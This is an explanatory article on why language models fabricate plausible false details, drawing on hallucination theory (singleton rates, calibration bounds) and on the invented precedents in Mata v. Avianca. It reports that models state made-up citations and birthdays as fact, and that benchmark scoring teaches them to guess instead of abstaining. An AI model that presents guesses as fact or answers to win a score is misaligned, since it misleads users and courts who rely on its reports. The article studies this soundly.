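# Why AI models fabricate details where plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths

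## What a fabricated detail is, and how to count its alternatives

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting it. Much of that text is correct, but sometimes a model cites a court decision that no court ever issued, or gives a wrong birthday for a real person, in a sentence that reads like all the others. Researchers call this a hallucination or a confabulation. A narrower term, "fabricated detail", is more useful for counting. It means a specific, plausible and false item (a case, title, number or date) that a model states as fact. Examples include a made-up page number and the invented precedents that lawyers cited in the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*.

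In many of the fields where models fabricate, plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, expect exponentially more plausible falsehoods than facts for details such as research citations or who ate what for lunch. Whether this imbalance causes the fabrication depends on what one counts, whether the model knows the fact, and whether it answers when it doesn't know.

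### How a model writes a citation to nothing

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model in two stages. During pretraining, they feed it a large body of text, the corpus, and adjust its internal settings so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually follow. During post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant by training it further on model answers and people's ratings, partly to reduce falsehoods. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the finished model still predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A search-enabled model can query the web or a database while it answers,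 which helps when it does so.

Nothing in the corpus marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the consequence with pet photographs. A program trained on millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the two apart. If each photo is labeled with the pet's birthday instead, the program will always make errors on new pets, however good the algorithm, because there is no pattern to find. Spelling resembles the first task because a spelling, like a sum, is a systematic fact, one that follows from a learnable rule. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, which no rule predicts, so a model must have seen it to know it.

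A bibliographic reference combines regular patterns with arbitrary facts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) collected 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One credits John Smith and Jane Doe with a 2021 article on avatar-based interaction in virtual environments, in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, volume 32, issue 12, pages 5600 to 5612. No such article exists in that volume, but the reference has the correct form. The authors come before the title, the journal suits a technical subject, and the second page number is larger than the first. A model can learn these patterns from any corpus with enough references. Which authors wrote which title is arbitrary, and a model that never learned the pairing still assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "I don't know" has a low probability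 at that point, the model produces a name or title that resembles those in real references.

### One birthday, 364 wrong answers

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday. Ignoring 29 February, there are 365 possible answers, and one is true. The other 364 are plausible alternatives, meaning false answers that have the right form and style and that a reader could not reject without looking up the answer. The false-to-true ratio is the number of plausible false answers to a question divided by the number of true ones, which here is 364.

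In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The definition counts only plausible alternatives because most strings of characters are nonsense that nobody would take for a date. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that an automated judge with web access examined 13,960 hallucinated answers from four small open models and found that 80.9% were the kind of answer the question called for. The rest included a vice-presidency at the publisher Condé Nast, given as an athlete's playing position. The count of plausible alternatives therefore covers most of these models' errors.

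### What exists and what is right

Discussions of hallucination often confuse the number of well-formed items that exist with the number that correctly answer the question. All 365 dates exist, but only one is a given person's birthday. A model therefore cannot invent a date as it can invent a court case. It can only attach a real date to the wrong person. The failure was different when Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and all three gave titles of dissertations he never wrote.

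An imaginary catalogue shows how much the two counts can differ. Suppose it identifies articles by eight-digit numbers, and 40 million of the 100 million possible numbers belong to an article. A random number then has a 40% chance of leading to a real article, so the odds against it are 1.5 to 1 if any real article counts. But only one number leads to the article the user asked about, which makes the odds against finding it at random 99,999,999 to 1.

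These counts correspond to two kinds of fabricated detail. A nonexistent item refers to nothing, like the 60 million unassigned numbers. A mismatched item is real but belongs to something else, like the other 39,999,999 assigned numbers. Both are wrong answers, so the false-to-true ratio includes both. The share of well-formed items that are real determines only how random errors divide between the two kinds. This division matters in practice because checking whether an item exists will catch nonexistent items but not mismatched ones.

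References complicate the scheme because they have parts. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, defines a chimeric reference as one whose elements are each plausible, and partly taken from real publications, but together describe a publication that does not exist. One example cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding multilingual speech. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on information retrieval. The citation can be classed as nonexistent when judged as a whole, or as a real name with the wrong authors and subject when judged by field. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative source matches all its essential fields, so a pure invention and a badly garbled real paper fall into the same class. Two studies of the same material can therefore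 report different shares of "nonexistent" references if one judges whole references and the other judges their fields.

Whether an item is correct depends as much on the question as on the item itself. If a user asks for any article about bees, thousands of articles are correct, and the answer has to do little more than name one that exists. If the user asks which article first reported a particular finding about bees, only one is correct. The same title can be right for the first request and a mismatched item for the second.

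### Three factors behind a fabrication rate

A high ratio does nothing on its own. A model that knows a birthday gives the right one regardless of how many wrong ones there are, and a model that abstains (declines to answer, or replies that it does not know) fabricates nothing. The rate of fabrication is therefore a product:

**fabrication rate = share of facts not known × share of those answered anyway × chance that a guess is wrong**

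The formula assumes that a model always answers correctly when it knows the fact, so it leaves out errors on known facts. Only the last factor directly contains the ratio of false answers to true ones. If a model guesses uniformly among *E* wrong answers and one right one, a guess is wrong with probability *E*/(*E* + 1). With several right answers, the same expression holds if *E* stands for the false-to-true ratio.

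If a model does not know 40% of the facts in some field but still answers 75% of the questions about those facts, it guesses on 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of all questions. The table shows how the result changes with the number of options.

| Options, one of them right | Chance that a guess is wrong | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 90% | 27% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 29.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 30% |

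Going from two options to ten nearly doubles the rate, but going from 365 to a million adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, because guesses about birthdays are almost always wrong already. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts that includes the same fraction, *E*/(*E* + 1).

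The middle factor has no such ceiling near its usual values, and it varies a great deal. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If we count every question a model failed to answer correctly as a fact it did not know, which is roughly fair where lucky guesses are rare, o4-mini answered anyway in 75 cases out of 76, and gpt-5-thinking-mini in 26 out of 78. o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers, even though the questions and their false-to-true ratios were the same for both models.

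Evidence from inside models also suggests that deciding to answer is separate from knowing the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before the first token of a reply. It compared the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer with the highest score among tokens that would begin an admission of ignorance. This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test, so the models carried some information about what they could not answer. Even so, the answering token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41%, depending on the model). Components in the earlier layers favoured an answer, and later ones counteracted them too weakly. Unlike questions about an obscure birthday, these questions had no definite answer or lacked a passage needed to find one. The 27% therefore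 doesn't estimate the middle factor for birthdays, but it supports treating that factor separately.

### Why guesses are not uniform

The expression *E*/(*E* + 1) assumes that a guess is equally likely to be any of the options. Models seldom guess this way, because some answers appear far more often than others in the corpus, partial knowledge rules some out, and post-training tends to sharpen the resulting preferences.

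Requests for random numbers isolate the sharpening, because no answer is more correct than another. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that models assign to each integer in a range, and compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. All 15 became less uniform. The change can be expressed as the effective number of alternatives, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy (a standard measure of spread). On Ansari's figures for the numbers 1 to 30, this falls from 29 to about 6.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from about 28 to one for gemma-3-4b, which picks 17 practically every time after tuning. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a uniform random number from 1 to 100 returned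 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Models may choose differently when the set of options is very large. When models chose a random four-digit PIN in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most spread their choices almost evenly over the 10,000 possibilities.

A small effective number does not by itself make a guess more accurate. Let *g*ᵢ be the probability that the model guesses answer *i*, and *t*ᵢ the probability that *i* is true, given everything the model has learned. The chance of a correct guess is the sum of *g*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ over all answers. If a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, every *t*ᵢ is 1/365, and the sum is 1/365 however the model distributes its guesses. A model that always answers "17 March" has an effective number of one but is still wrong 364 times in 365.

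Concentrating probability on a few answers reduces fabrication if the model is calibrated, which means that statements to which it gives a probability of 20% are true 20% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model has narrowed a player's birthplace to five cities and gives each a probability of 20%. Its guesses are then wrong four times out of five, however many cities exist, and the fabrication rate in the worked example drops from about 30% to 24%. In this case, the effective number can replace the raw count.

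Real guesses fall somewhere between these cases. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that older models' wrong answers were "far from random". When GPT-3.5 gave wrong birthplaces for basketball players, it named only about 13 different cities per 100 errors, compared with 79 different names per 100 for film directors. Well-known cities are a sensible guess, since more people come from them. But across six models and three sets of questions, the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765, far higher than sensible guessing would justify.

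*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates confabulations, in the narrow sense of arbitrary wrong answers, from systematic errors, such as a popular misconception learned from the training data. On a yes-or-no question, a misconception can make a model wrong every time, while uniform guessing would be wrong half the time.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The claim that the false-to-true ratio explains fabrication can mean two things. The weak form is that fabrication rates are high only where the ratio is high. Arithmetic supports this, at least for guesses. If there is one wrong answer for every right one, a model that knows nothing and always answers will be wrong half the time, and any knowledge or abstention will lower that rate. A field with a ratio near one and a fabrication rate of 80% would count against the weak form and suggest misconceptions instead of guesswork.

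The strong form of the hypothesis is that fabrication keeps rising with the ratio, however high the ratio gets. This needs much stronger evidence, because the last factor is already close to its maximum once the effective number of alternatives passes a few dozen. If models fabricate identifiers with billions of possible values more often than birthdays, the difference has to come mostly from the other two factors. The identifiers may have had less exposure, meaning they appeared less often in the training text, or models may abstain less when asked for them. The ratio could still matter indirectly, for instance if long arbitrary strings are harder to memorise than dates. To show that, one would need to compare facts with similar exposure and similar rates of abstention, and find that fabrication still rises with the ratio.

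## What the theory says about the ratio

Two theoretical papers start from the observation that falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. In their formulas, the main term is the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, and the false-to-true ratio is a small correction. The formulas therefore do little to explain why fabrication would keep rising with the ratio.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

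Kalai and Vempala start from the statistical problem of estimating how much of a large population a sample has missed. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the probability that the next draw is something new roughly equals the share of draws so far that produced an item seen only once.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The next birthday statement then has about a 20% chance of concerning someone the corpus has not covered. If you remove any one statement, the other 999 lack its fact exactly when that fact appears only once, which is true of 20% of the statements. New statements should contain facts missing from the corpus at about the same rate.

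Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. The later OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang uses a close variant, the singleton rate, which counts questions answered exactly once in the training data, ignoring replies of "I don't know". The two differ so little that "singleton rate" can refer to both.

### From missing facts to fabricated ones

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of real text, where new facts keep appearing. To predict well, the model therefore has to give some probability to statements it has never seen.

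Kalai and Vempala illustrate the consequence with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant. People write such sentences, so it is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if a program writes the whole sentence itself, with a name, a day and a place, the sentence is almost certainly false.

Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

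- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training data contains no errors.
- Facts are sparse, meaning that false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Facts are regular, meaning that once the training data is fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in real text.

A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it gives a probability of one in a million have that same average probability in real text, and likewise at every other probability level. Calibration word by word is not enough, because old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, have it and still produce mostly gibberish. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this standard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

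For at least 99% of possible training sets, the theorem then gives this lower bound, where *n* is the number of documents:

**fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n***

Facts absent from the training data make up a share of real text roughly equal to the singleton rate. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements about that much probability in total. Few of those statements are true, and the model has no way to tell which, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods.

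The ratio appears only in the third term, which subtracts 300 divided by the ratio from the bound. When there are 30,000 falsehoods per fact, the term subtracts one percentage point, and when there are a million it subtracts 0.03. Beyond 30,000, no further increase in the ratio can raise the bound by more than a point. At the birthday ratio of 364, the term subtracts 82 points, which leaves no guarantee unless the singleton rate is higher than that. The factor of 300 makes the bound hold for 99% of training sets. A bound that holds for only half of them needs a factor of 6, which reduces the correction for birthdays to 1.6 points.

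No proof could raise the general lower bound on fabrication much above the singleton rate, however far falsehoods outnumber truths. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude learner that memorises every fact in its training data. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, it picks an unseen statement at random, and otherwise it repeats a memorised fact. This learner is almost perfectly calibrated, and it fabricates no more often than the singleton rate, whatever the ratio of falsehoods to truths.

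Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, distinguish two consequences of the theorem, whether a calibrated model must fabricate at all and how often it does so. The ratio affects whether the model must fabricate, because the bound guarantees fabrication only when the singleton rate exceeds the correction. How often it fabricates depends on the singleton rate. They also point out that the result relies heavily on the regularity assumption, which gives unseen statements equal expected probabilities. Without that assumption, the correction grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. For a corpus of a million documents, the ratio would then have to reach 30 billion to reduce the correction to one percentage point.

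Kalai and Vempala extend the bound to several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate. If two types both have very high ratios of plausible falsehoods to truths, a calibrated base model should fabricate more of the type with the higher singleton rate, even if the other type has a thousand times as many plausible alternatives.

### Generating text and judging it

The 2024 theorem covers text that a model writes without a prompt, and assumes the model cannot abstain. The OpenAI paper adds prompts and abstention, and derives its bounds by comparing writing statements with the easier task of judging them.

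The judging task works as follows. Half the test items are valid statements that follow the distribution of the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier must say which are which. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if its own probability for that statement exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

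**error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ**

With prompts, |*V*| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong ones. δ measures a mild form of miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output lies above the acceptance threshold with how much real text does.

The proof shows why the ratio is subtracted. The classifier wrongly accepts a false statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so each wrongly accepted one adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

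The classifier wrongly rejects true statements when the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements as often as they appear in real text. For each prompt, at most |*V*| of these are true, and each true one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is therefore the largest share of the output that can be both low-probability and true. The rest of the low-probability output is false. For a birthday, where "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

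Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training makes such easy improvements. This account fits measurements on GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

### A singleton rate of 20%

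Theorem 2 applies this result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which the theorem treats as a random choice among the options, so that nothing but the training data reveals it. If *E* is the number of wrong answers per question, then with 99% probability every learning method satisfies

**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ *E* − sampling term − δ**

and at least one calibrated method achieves

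**error rate ≤ singleton rate × *E* ÷ (*E* + 1) + sampling term**

That method memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise guesses uniformly. The fraction *E*/(*E* + 1) is again the chance that a uniform guess is wrong.

The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 20%, without the sampling terms and with perfect calibration.

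| Wrong answers per question | Lower bound, any method | Upper bound, best-known method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10% |
| 10 | none | 18.2% |
| 364 | 19.45% | 19.95% |
| 1,000,000 | just under 20% | just under 20% |

The upper bound levels off, just as the fabrication rate did in the earlier table of guesses. By contrast, raising the singleton rate from 20% to 40% would double the bound in every row. The bound describes one good learner, so a model that forgets facts it has seen can do worse.

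The sampling terms can be large enough to matter. The term in the lower bound is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This is 11.8 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion, so the theorem gives a useful bound only for large collections of facts.

Theorem 3 deals with questions that have exactly one acceptable answer among *C* options, where abstaining is not allowed. It needs no assumption about calibration:

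**error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × lowest judging error that this family of models can reach**

The factor in front is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four, 1.8 for ten and 1.995 for 365. It never reaches 2, so for a given difficulty of judging, more options can at most double the bound, and most of the increase comes within the first ten. If a family of models cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, its judging error is one half and the bound becomes 1 − 1/*C*, which is again *E*/(*E* + 1).

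The paper's example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time.

### Why misspellings are rare

Replacing one letter of "greetings" gives 225 possible misspellings, and replacing two gives 22,500, while a birthday has only 364 wrong answers. Yet models misstate obscure birthdays more often than they misspell ordinary words, so the ratio of falsehoods to truths does not drive errors.

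The leading term of Theorem 1, which is twice the judging error, explains this. Spelling is systematic, so a classifier that has seen enough correct text can recognise a misspelling it has not seen before. Its judging error is close to zero, and so is the leading term, however many misspellings are possible. No classifier can do better than chance on a birthday that is missing from the corpus, so the judging error is close to one half and the bound on the writing error is close to 100%.

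Addition is a better example than spelling, because readers notice most misspellings, so these arguably hardly count as plausible alternatives. The sum of two four-digit numbers has thousands of wrong totals of the right length, and a reader would have to do the calculation to reject many of them. A model that has learned to add can give the correct total without having seen that particular sum.

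A model can still get systematic facts wrong if it is badly suited to the rule behind them. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It probably miscounted because it handles the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, has the same set of possible wrong answers, but it spells the word out and counts correctly.

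### Experiments that change how often facts appear

Outsiders can't count the singletons in a commercial chatbot's training data, so the cleanest tests use models trained for the purpose. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often records were repeated, they moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100%.

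The share of the models' generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It was well below the singleton rate at the upper end. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography had seven attributes, including a birth date, a college and an employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons fabricated less and learned faster.

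The two researchers also manipulated miscalibration directly. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. In the smaller T5 model, fabrication fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts it had learned, and so less likely to produce uncertain ones. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased fabrication, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

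Miao and Kearns drew the attributes in their biographies from fixed pools, such as 100,000 names and 174 college majors. Changing exposure changed the fabrication rate even though the pools stayed the same. But they did not vary the size of the pools while holding exposure constant, so their results support the main term of the theory and leave its treatment of the ratio untested. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

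### When some unseen statements are likelier than others

Regularity is the assumption that fits real knowledge worst. People have habits, authors stay in their fields, and a chemist can say which untested compound is more promising. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns by multiplying the correction by *r*, where the most likely unseen statement is *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. When patterns are strong, *r* becomes so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

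Under strict regularity, a model could almost never state a new truth. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides all statements into three groups and applies regularity only to the third. The first group contains statements that appear in the training data. The second is a "frontier" of candidates that the data makes credible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The third contains the remaining statements, which are arbitrary.

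On the frontier, a model should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for each fabrication. That means one discovery per fabrication if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and four fabrications per discovery if every candidate has a 20% chance, as in the earlier example of a calibrated guess among five birthplaces. These proportions don't depend on how many arbitrary falsehoods lie beyond the frontier. The raw ratio matters only for output that falls outside the frontier.

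In this version, the singleton rate still limits how much probability a calibrated model gives to unseen statements, and therefore how many discoveries it can make. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose materials with specified properties. They trained the models on a November 2024 database snapshot and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They counted a combination of chemical elements as a singleton if it occurred once in the training set.

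As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b identified exactly within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A second task, on edits to DNA sequences, showed the same trend. On unseen materials from the older snapshot, the model produced more wrong formulas as well as more correct ones. When the researchers trained the model for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the gain in discoveries disappeared, as their bounds predict.

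These experiments make the singleton rate look less like a defect in the data. The same probability mass produces both new truths and fabrications, and α and β determine the tradeoff between them. Both are hard to estimate, so the theory does not yet make numerical predictions for any real domain.

### How far the other assumptions hold

Kalai and Vempala limit each document to one fact for convenience, and they consider this a restriction that more notation could remove. They concede that real documents with several facts might bring fabrication below their bound. For example, a biography that gives a graduation year narrows down the birth year.

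Assuming error-free training data is generous, because a model can also copy mistakes. The OpenAI paper therefore predicts higher error rates from real corpora. The singleton rate would not reflect this problem, because a popular misconception may appear thousands of times and, by that measure, look like a fact the model should know well.

Theorem 2 also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the answers appear in the training data. The paper calls this unrealistic. If obscure people come up more often in users' questions than in the training data, the share of wrong answers can far exceed the singleton rate.

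The largest restriction is that the bounds apply only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. The bounds do not apply to it because it is badly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. The theorem does not rule out post-training that makes a chatbot behave more like this program.

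### Why guessing survives post-training

The OpenAI paper says models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right, so a model optimised for such tests learns to answer. Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores conversations from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain fabrications, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user. "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4.

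Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points. A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of about −9, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. Under ordinary grading, the same guess earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

The small size of that reward limits the argument. The expected gain from a blind guess shrinks as the ratio rises, and with a million alternatives it is a millionth of a point. Rewarding lucky guesses can therefore hardly train a model to invent long identifiers directly. It could do so indirectly if models learn a general habit of answering from questions where a guess has a fair chance of being right, then apply that habit where a guess has almost none. In that case, the middle factor of the fabrication rate, the share of unknown facts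 that a model answers anyway, would depend more on the model's training history than on the domain.

### References as a test case

Scholarly references are among the best-known fabrications, yet Kalai and Vempala conclude that their theorem gives no reason to expect them. Except for very recent ones, publications seldom appear only once. Other articles cite them, indexes list them, and even uncited ones appear on their authors' web pages and CVs. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and so should the statistical pressure to fabricate them, despite the enormous number of plausible references that do not exist.

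Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible instead. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop this idea for a model that has seen every fact and only has to tell facts from non-facts. They prove that, when facts are sparse, the best use of limited memory is to give all facts and some falsehoods the same high confidence rather than to forget some facts, so fabrication can occur without any singletons.

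*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that recognises every fact and stores *b* bits of information about each must also accept at least a share 2^(−*b*) of all falsehoods as true, again in the limit where facts are sparse. With 10 bits per fact, that minimum is about one falsehood in a thousand. The paper also shows that learned rules and arbitrary facts compete for the same memory, so a model can get better at reasoning without having more room for references.

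The minimum share of falsehoods a model accepts does not depend on the ratio, but the number it accepts does. At 10 bits per fact, the model cannot tell an average of 0.36 wrong answers from the truth when a question has 364 wrong answers, and nearly 1,000 when it has a million. Keeping the average below one takes about 8.5 bits in the first case and 20 in the second. Arbitrary facts with more alternatives therefore take more memory to tell apart from those alternatives, although the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. This is the only way the strong hypothesis could hold under the theory. The calculation extends a result about single statements to whole questions, so it needs support from measured fabrication rates.

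If singletons are the main cause, models should often fabricate references only for very recent or barely mentioned works. If memory is the constraint, models should also fabricate references to works that appear many times in the corpus, and larger models should do so less often.

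## Case law: invented precedents and real statutes

Models invent court decisions even though these, like scholarly references, seldom appear only once in a large corpus. By Kalai and Vempala's reasoning, such inventions should be rare. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

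Law is a useful field for testing how the ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths affects fabrication, because legal sources vary widely in number and fame. A precedent is one of millions of decisions, while a statute may have fewer than a hundred numbered articles. Some cases appear in every textbook, while others are rarely mentioned outside the volume that printed them. In the tests so far, a source's fame predicts errors much better than the number of alternatives does.

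### The parts of a case citation

American lawyers identify a decision by its parties and by the place where a publisher printed it. One citation filed in *Mata v. Avianca* reads:

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The names are the two sides in the case. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints opinions of the federal courts of appeals. The opinion supposedly begins on page 1339 of volume 925. The brackets give the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year.

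The table gives a rough count of the alternatives for each part. It assumes 999 volumes of about 1,400 pages each, and names drawn from 10,000 surnames and 10,000 companies.

| Part | In the example | Possible values | What narrows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names | Varghese, China Southern Airlines | 100 million pairs | The subject of the dispute |
| Volume | 925 | 999 | The year |
| First page | 1339 | 1,400 | Almost nothing |
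| Court | 11th Cir. | 13 | The reporter |
| Year | 2019 | About 30 | The volume |

Names, volumes and pages allow about 140 trillion citations in the third series of the Federal Reporter, and very few of them exist. According to Hicks, CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, held more than 18 million citations in November 2026. These cover a smaller number of decisions, because one decision can have several citations. The Supreme Court's *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, for example, is both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599. The database is incomplete, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that it could not resolve roughly 10% of the real citations in their dataset. But even if all 18 million citations belonged to the third series, well-formed citations would outnumber real ones by nearly eight million to one.

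Opinions fill case reporters almost from cover to cover, so a volume and page number alone will nearly always lead to some real case, and a random citation is fictitious mainly because its party names don't match the case found there.

### An invented case at a real address

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and *Varghese* was one of the results.

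In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) described what he found when he checked the *Varghese* decision. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Page 1339 of volume 925 is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a D.C. Circuit decision that begins on page 1291. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The three judges named on the opinion are real, but one of them sits on a different court.

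*Varghese* is therefore both a nonexistent item and a mismatched one. No case by that name exists, but its volume, page and docket number are real and belong to other cases. As with chimeric references, its class depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues' paper uses "case name mismatch" only for a citation that joins two different real cases, which would exclude *Varghese*. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, requires only that the citation point to a real case other than the one named, which would include it.

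The text of *Varghese* cites further decisions that do not exist, and ChatGPT supplied others separately. Castel looked up their addresses too.

| Invented citation | Real case on that page | Year matches | Court matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from p. 1291 | Yes | No |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from p. 352 | Yes | No |
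| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, from p. 121 | Yes | Yes |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from p. 1153 | Yes | Yes |
| *Gen. Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, from p. 709 | Yes | No |
| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, from p. 1269 | Yes | Yes |
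| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from p. 1235 | Yes | Yes |
| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th*, from p. 455 | Yes | No |

The year matches in every row. Each volume covers a short period, so a model can learn to infer the year from the volume number. The court matches in half the rows, which is more than random choice would produce, though eight citations are too few to prove much. As with invented references, ChatGPT had learned the regular patterns but not which name belongs to which page.

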